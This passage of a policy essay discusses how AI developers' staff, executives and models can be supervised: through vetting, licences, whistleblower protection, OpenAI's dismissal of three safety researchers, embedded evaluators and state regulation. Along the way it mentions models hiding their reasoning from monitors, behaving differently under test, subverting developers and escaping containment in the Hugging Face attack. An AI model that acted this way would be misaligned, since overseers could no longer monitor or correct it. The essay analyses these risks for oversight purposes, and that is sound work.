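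Just Security proposes matching the vetting to the access, as defence contractors and chip makers have done for decades. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so these firms write plans that set out who may see what. At an AI developer, most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or test whether they can help with weapons would face a review of their foreign contacts, such as regular travel, business ties and dealings with another government's agents. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, which would continue after they were hired.

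This is a reasonable compromise because it depends mainly on conduct and access, though nationality would still matter. US rules on military technology include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security accepts that developers may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

Under California employment law, a company that uses an outside investigator's report on a job candidate must give the candidate written notice, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since nobody should give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

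A candidate would find it very hard to challenge such a recommendation if it were wrong. The government could also use such recommendations to quietly keep people it dislikes out of jobs that shape how models behave, which is worrying if heads of state are among those who might use AI to seize power. Letting candidates appeal to a judge with clearance to see the evidence would reduce both dangers.

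### Licences, oaths and codes of conduct

A background check cannot show whether someone is competent or would know what to do with a dubious instruction. In 2018 two Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Harry Shum, raised the idea of a Hippocratic oath for people who write AI software, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni adapted a modern version of the doctors' oath for them. The British Computer Society, a professional body, has argued that people in high-stakes AI jobs should be registered professionals who meet independent standards. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI, but he meant licensing a company's work, not its staff.

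A licence would have to certify some kind of knowledge, whereas an oath shows only that someone has sworn it. The failed licence for software engineers shows how hard it is to decide what knowledge to require. For now, an examination for AI developers could cover little more than settled matters, such as how to record a change or declare a conflict of interest.

The best argument for a licence comes from what developers say about their jobs. According to Maastricht University, Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior developers, and many knew that their work had an ethical side but felt they lacked the tools and supportive colleagues to make good decisions. A developer who receives an unethical request can quit, do the job badly on purpose or claim that it is technically impossible. They can also blow the whistle, but whistleblowers often lose their careers and a lot of money and prestige.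 A licence would also let developers tell the manager that they could lose the right to work if they complied. This would help only if the manager could not give the task to an unlicensed person or an AI agent instead.

Developers may describe themselves in interviews more favorably than they behave, and those who agree to discuss ethics with a doctoral researcher may be unusually reflective. Griffin thinks nearly everyone has a price, and that people go along more easily when they contribute only a small piece of a system. But she also thinks developers do not take themselves seriously as moral actors partly because nobody else does. Her example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to be fraudsters. By her account, the public discussion never included the people who had set the algorithm's parameters.

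Griffin points out that fairness has half a dozen definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. An examiner therefore couldn't mark one definition as correct, but could fail a candidate who didn't know they had to choose. Codes of conduct can also cover more than technical knowledge. The ACM's code of ethics requires computing professionals to report signs of risk that might result in harm, and says they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but nobody needs to be a member to work on a frontier model. A duty to report also gives little protection to an employee whose company can dismiss them for obeying it.

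### Staff who warn outsiders

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know much more about the risks than they have to disclose, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop contracts that forbid criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, support open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

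OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to disparage the company. In July 2024 whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could also penalise workers who wanted to raise concerns with federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley worried in a letter to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes the company's reply that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May, and that its policy protected their right to raise issues with any government agency.

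California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

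The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and reports of security lapses as well as dangers to the public. A whistleblower who won a case could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

Some staff have sought protection by speaking out together, since it is difficult for companies to fire a thousand people. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for AI development to slow down so that safety research could keep up. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories including herself and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of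 pacing in September, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed, because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had by then resigned with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Signatories can tell the public that they are worried, but confidentiality agreements generally stop them from publishing the test results or designs that worry them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

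On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working towards an answer. These notes can reveal a plan to misbehave, and OpenAI staff used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That summer, Balesni argued inside the company against new designs that would hide the notes from people. He says he also shared his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt and left out company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help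 with it.

On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app, to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

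OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company said the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

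The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and she says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

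Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since a sincere critic can break a confidentiality rule and a company can enforce its rules most strictly against its critics. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he described as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has said he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

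A developer is entitled to protect its designs and has good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach, judged the case and chose the penalty, even though the researchers had been criticising its plans. By contrast, a British doctor who might lose the right to practise gets a hearing before a separate tribunal.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. In an open letter on 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz says the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and he considers the rules on outside contacts an important early test.

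The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR. It had not done so by the end of October, when it announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood researchers inside the company. METR said, however, that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They requested answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

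On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports. No court has tested the allegations. The suit could reveal what staff told their managers before the attack.

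### Which measures reach the executives

Most of these measures are easier to apply to junior staff than to the executives who direct them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They cite Enron, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos as evidence of the harm that concentrated power can do without accountability. They still consider junior engineers a risk, because these engineers handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives.

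A developer's own vetting is unlikely to stop its chief executive, because the vetters work for that executive. A government could require clearance for everyone who can override the controls, including executives, but a background check would reveal little new about a famous person whose history is already public. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about a temptation that may arise only once a company has a far more powerful system than anyone else, and no check of someone's past can show how they would respond to that.

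A licence would bind executives better if it covered named managers, as the British regime for senior bankers does. Two-person approval can also bind them if nobody can override it and the second approver's job does not depend on the first. In most companies everyone's job depends on the chief executive, so one of the approvers, or at least a copy of the log, would have to be outside the company.

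Whistleblower protection is probably the measure most likely to constrain top executives, because they still need staff to carry out their orders. But SB 53 may not protect an engineer whose chief executive orders her to build a secret loyalty into a model, because her job is to train models, not to assess their risks. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct or refuse to take part in it, but planting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal. Legislators could extend SB 53 to everyone who works on a model, including contractors. They could also add independent assessors to the list of people who may receive a protected report, so that someone in Korbak's position would know he could legally tell METR about a danger.

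## Independent auditors and embedded evaluators

An employee who sees something dangerous needs someone outside the company to tell, preferably someone who already knows how the company works. An independent assessor could be that person and could also find problems that employees have missed. By December 2026 six large American companies had agreed in the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI had reached agreements with several of these assessors. Their usefulness will depend on how much they can see and how much power the developer keeps over them.

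There are four main designs:

| Design | What the outsider examines | Who chooses the outsider | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off test | A nearly finished model | The developer | The developer decides |
| Periodic audit | The company's practices and its models | Usually the developer | A critical report, or a published summary of one |
| Embedded evaluator | Training, internal use and decisions, as they happen | The developer | A public report, with some parts removed |
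| Verification organization | The company, against the organization's own standards | The developer, from a list that government approves | Loss of a certificate and the legal protection that comes with it |

### From one-off tests to embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testing mostly meant a short examination of a model just before release. Evaluators give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI valued such tests as a way to check its safety claims and protect against blind spots. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic informal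 and said it did not yet have formal commitments of access.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks this approach starts too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal gaps in those procedures. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The Hugging Face attack supports Apollo's argument because it happened during development, before there was a final version for outsiders to test.

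A periodic audit covers the company as well as its models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. Its founding paper, which had 47 co-authors, defined four AI Assurance Levels and argued that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels partly address the ACM's worry that people would read too much into a licence, because a grade that shows how closely auditors looked is less misleading than a plain certificate.

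From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to MINT Research, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. As with the 737 MAX, the usefulness of a compliance audit depends on the quality of the rules.

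An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. They can then check whether the company does what it says. They are also more likely than a visiting auditor to hear about a problem while there is still time to fix it.

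Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one in public. Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Specific claims are much harder to blur than general assurances. But a developer that helps choose the claims may leave out the one it is least sure of, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

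### Regulatory markets and Ball's private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. A government would set the results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to choose a regulator but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expected this competition to produce better supervision tools, some of them using AI.

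Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version of this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies that had enough expertise and were independent of the industry. A developer that joined one would face a yearly audit against that body's published safety and security standards. In exchange, people harmed by someone who misused the developer's model could not sue the developer for negligence or a defective product. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection.

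Ball compares AI to other technologies that support much of the economy. If a criminal uses a telephone to defraud people, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. A general-purpose model has even more possible uses, and he worries that a court could call almost any misuse of it foreseeable. He expects that, without a scheme like his, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first standards for AI safety, based on whichever cases reach them.

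Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of their models. One of Ball's examples is a model that escapes from its secure environment and harms other people. That is close to what happened at Hugging Face fifteen months later, so joining the scheme would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over the attack. But a person harmed by a criminal who used a certified model would usually have no claim against the developer, even if the auditors had missed an obvious flaw.

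Ball offers some softer versions. One would limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Another would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let a claimant prove otherwise. That seems fairer to victims, though Ball warns that some developers might then not join.

Ball proposes supervising the whole company because models get small updates almost weekly. This would also cover models that only staff can use, which a rule about public releases would miss.

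Developers might all join the most lenient body. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the commission revoke the licence of any negligent body, which would end the legal protection of all its clients at once. Each client would then have a reason to avoid a body that was too lenient with the others. This is clever, but the commission might hesitate to punish several careful companies because their auditor had overlooked a careless one. Governments have similarly hesitated to destroy large accounting firms.

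Legislators have begun to build parts of such a system. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, published its own plan for independent verification organizations in June 2025 (CNBC, 2026). In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets standards for these organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. He also gathered a group of experts to advise him in November on whether developers should have to admit embedded evaluators and what counts as an adequate audit (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

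In July 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Verification organizations are a key part of the bill, and OpenAI's head of global affairs said he had told one of its sponsors that the company liked that part. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the two California bills. The companies may sincerely want better checks, but if Stigler was right about how industries shape regulation, legislators should look closely at the details developers ask for.

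### Who should choose the auditor

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks verification organizations could keep questions of fact apart from political ones. Government would decide which results it wanted and what to do about failures, while specialists judged whether a developer had met the standard. Ministers would then find it harder to adjust the facts to suit a policy. Freedman also thinks government licensing is needed to keep evaluators honest. Without it, he told CNBC, they might depend on the big labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to please them.

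Scholl doubts that the facts would stay out of politics for long. He points out that evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of political fights. He also criticises Fathom's plan because an organization's main penalty for a bad developer is refusing to certify it, which also cuts off the organization's own income. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a private regulator could punish a developer without losing it as a client.

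He does not expect customers to demand stricter checks either. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code, because they will suffer if it burns down. A business that buys an AI system may bear little of the harm the system could do, so it might prefer a developer that can add features quickly because its auditor is lenient.

The comparison with vaccines shows that independent testing does not end political arguments. The testing can still be useful, though, and a government agency that ran the tests itself would face even more political pressure. Scholl's point about incentives is much stronger. Freedman sees the same danger, but a licence only helps if the government is likely to notice a lenient auditor and the penalty is large enough to deter leniency.

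An example with invented numbers shows how large that penalty might need to be. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $10 million a year and will replace an auditor that is strict. Over five years, being strict costs the auditor $50 million in fees. If the auditor is lenient, there is a 10 per cent chance that the government finds out and fines it, so the expected fine is a tenth of the full amount. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore be lenient unless the fine is more than $500 million.

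More generally, the fine has to exceed L ÷ p, where L is the income the auditor loses by being strict and p is the chance that the government catches it being lenient. FTX's accountants paid less than 1/600 of $500 million. A small auditor would go bankrupt before it could pay a $500 million fine.

Revoking the auditor's licence would hurt more than a small fine, because the auditor would lose its other clients too. But if it had five clients each paying $10 million a year, it would lose at most $250 million in fees over five years. A 10 per cent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $25 million, half of what the auditor gains by being lenient. It would need more than ten clients of this size for the threat to deter it, and only a handful of companies make frontier models.

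The calculation changes if the developer no longer controls the fee. All developers could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, which would pay each auditor the same amount whatever it reported. L would then be zero, and any real chance of a fine would make it more profitable to be strict than lenient. Assigning auditors at random would have a similar effect, because a strict auditor would be as likely as a lenient one to get the next job.

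However, developers could reward a friendly auditor in other ways. If they offered it consulting work worth $2 million a year, it would risk losing $10 million over five years by being strict, and the necessary fine would rise to $100 million. Pooled funding therefore needs something like the American ban on auditors selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

The government could also improve its chance of catching lenient auditors. If a second auditor repeated half of all audits and always noticed leniency, p would rise from 10 to 50 per cent. The necessary fine would fall to $100 million under the original arrangement, and to $20 million if the auditor risked only the consulting work.

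The true figures would probably be lower, because real auditors also care about their reputations and about being right, and they do not keep the whole fee as profit. But even much lower figures would far exceed what FTX's accountants paid.

Random assignment would end competition for the developer's approval, as Scholl warned, but auditors could compete on accuracy instead if the government gave more work to those whose findings held up when someone else repeated the audit. This would cost more and require officials who could tell a good audit from a bad one, but it seems better than letting developers choose their auditors.

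Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations which commission an assessment only because the law requires one tend to do the minimum. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California assembly who worked on both of the state's bills, worries more about companies that volunteer for tests just to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right, but a company that does the minimum because the law requires it still does more than it would if it were free to skip the audit.

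### Who pays the evaluators

METR has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. It relies on donations and says it accepts no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also took no payment for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff. OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion from investors, more than 400 times what METR's donors had promised. A group funded by donations can offend a developer without losing its income, but METR is too small to watch several developers closely all year.

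METR works for free, but it is not fully independent because only the developers can give it access. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Pooled funding would stop a developer from withholding an auditor's fee, but the developer could still refuse to let the auditor in or show it very little. The law would have to require access as well.

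Anthropic also pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would be about fourteen times METR's commitments. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has broader commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic says there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. In a blog post that CNBC quotes, it favours pooled or government funding in the long run.

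An evaluator's other ties to a developer can matter as much as the fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns about evaluators who own shares in the company, depend on it for regular contracts or hope to work there later. This is a problem in a small field where many experts have worked for a developer and may still hold its shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

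Koivula and Tlaie suggest learning from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers and insure them. Industry paid for its own inspectors, but because the association also insured the boilers, it stood to lose money if it passed a dangerous one. AI evaluators currently have no such financial stake in being right.

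### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed how little outsiders can do in a short visit. Two METR employees and Greenblatt initially had two days at OpenAI and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgment and reliability. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

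On 12 September Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. When the companies then negotiated terms with the evaluators, both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

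Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The lack of access to the architecture could matter because a model's design affects how easily people can monitor it, the issue Balesni had argued about at OpenAI.

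METR has the best terms that Anthropic offers outside evaluators. The company is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give SecureBio more access and freedom later.

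OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- METR will look for bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions.
- Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to test its four claims about subversion.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
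- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training and correct bad behaviour.

Goodfire's role is the least like supervision. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company helping to fix a model is poorly placed to judge it independently.

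The other three have less access than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

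Conversations with staff are an even bigger problem. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about her manager may therefore have to let the company know before Apollo can hear it. After the dismissals in October, many would probably keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

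OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems fair, though the programme may satisfy the White House accord, which asked only for an independent assessment, not employee-level access.

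The pilots could still lead to better arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. Transluce's staff were due to start the pilot only in early December, so the public will have to wait for its findings. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have already asked for stronger terms in an open letter. They want developers to admit several groups, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and leave the evaluators in full control of what they write.

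### Who may publish and who can order a stop

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A full account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and rivals could copy a published training method. But a company can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and the public cannot tell why it withheld a particular finding.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is a good compromise because a company that redacts too much will have to explain why.

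OpenAI's terms are stricter. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the removals seriously affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model, so it could find something alarming and be unable to tell the public. Outside scrutiny would add most for these models, because users have no chance to discover their faults.

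Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but probably not how serious it was.

Evaluators may also have to wait before they publish. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers often give software companies this kind of notice so that the company can repair a flaw before criminals learn about it. The wait is reasonable if it has a firm deadline, because a developer should not be able to delay a report by taking longer over the repair.

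An opinion column in Financial Express proposes that when an evaluator and a developer disagree about what to leave out of the public version of a report, an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note that the two sides disagreed. The developer could correct errors and add evidence but would not have the final say.

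None of the published terms lets an evaluator order a developer to stop. At OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is that Transluce can take concerns directly to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Transluce will also give the committee its full, unredacted report. This is probably the most valuable part of the agreement, because people with the power to act will see all of Transluce's findings, including any about internal models. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and shares its weaknesses.

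Everywhere else, evaluators mostly have to rely on publicity. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues, more harshly, that evaluations only make sense if regulations require outside audits and action when the results are bad, and that evaluations take effort away from passing such regulations. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California's legislators have written laws around outside auditors, so evaluation work does not seem to have displaced legislation there. But a duty to publish a summary does not include a duty to act on it, so the criticism about requiring action still stands.

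Giving evaluators a veto would create its own problems. A small non-profit that could stop a release worth billions of dollars would face enormous pressure and possibly ruinous lawsuits. It would also be unelected, and the developer may have chosen it. A better rule would require evaluators to report any serious danger at once to a public authority that could order the work to stop, and would protect them from losing access for reporting it.

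## Supervision by the state

Only a government can create an authority with the legal power to stop a developer's work. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies let them in, on terms the companies negotiated. A regulator acting under a statute can demand documents, test a model without its maker's consent, and punish a company that refuses to comply.

A government can also bind every developer in its territory. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if others didn't, because it expected less careful companies to carry on, and an agreement among competitors might break competition law. A legal limit avoids both problems. It doesn't bind developers working abroad, though, and Trump's main argument against restraining American developers is that Chinese ones would overtake them. But a government can set conditions for anyone who sells in its market, and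 it can negotiate with other governments, which a company can hardly do.

Voters can remove the officials in charge, but nobody outside a developer can vote out the people who write its model specification. AI seems to have mattered in the congressional elections of November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The figure is limited evidence of a mandate to supervise developers, because it combines AI with data centres and some of these voters may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

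### What a state could require

A licensing law forbids companies to train or release certain models without permission. The developer submits evidence, and officials grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. They can also withdraw it later. If the law requires a licence before training, officials can examine the developer's security, records and rules about who may change the data, and they can set conditions on internal use, but they have no finished model to test. If the law requires a licence before release, officials can examine the finished model, but staff may already have been using it for months. A licence before release would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which came from a test inside OpenAI.

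Disclosure duties are much lighter than licensing. A developer has to publish its safety framework, describe each new model and report serious incidents, but does not need anyone's approval. Legislators can introduce these duties before there is agreement on what a safe model is. But because the company describes itself, disclosure achieves little unless somebody can check the description and act on it.

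Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary auditing scheme with legal protection for developers, has also argued for supervising the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to laws that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model of a new type that works through a problem before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Lawyers would also have to settle what counts as training, such as whether to include a run that fails and has to restart.

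Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, which in the United States would probably mean five to ten firms. Financial regulators already supervise whole companies because risky products change faster than the rules. The supervisor could then examine a company's practices as well as its models, including how it watches for sabotage by insiders. This form of state supervision best fits the problem of trusted staff because it covers the people and procedures that produce the next model as well as the current one. But it could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous, so a law would probably also need a test based on models.

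The state could also own the developers, or merge their work into one national project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Public ownership would remove shareholders' demand for profit and end the race between American companies, though not the race with other countries.

A state AI project would have a conflict of interest similar to that of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission took over the country's nuclear programme after the Second World War, and from 1954 it both promoted private nuclear power and regulated it. Critics complained that it could not do both jobs properly, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A state AI project would also give one government exclusive access to the most capable models, which Davidson,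 Finnveden and Hadshar think would make a coup easier. The people programming the models would still hold positions of trust and need a supervisor outside the project.

### The laws in force in December 2026

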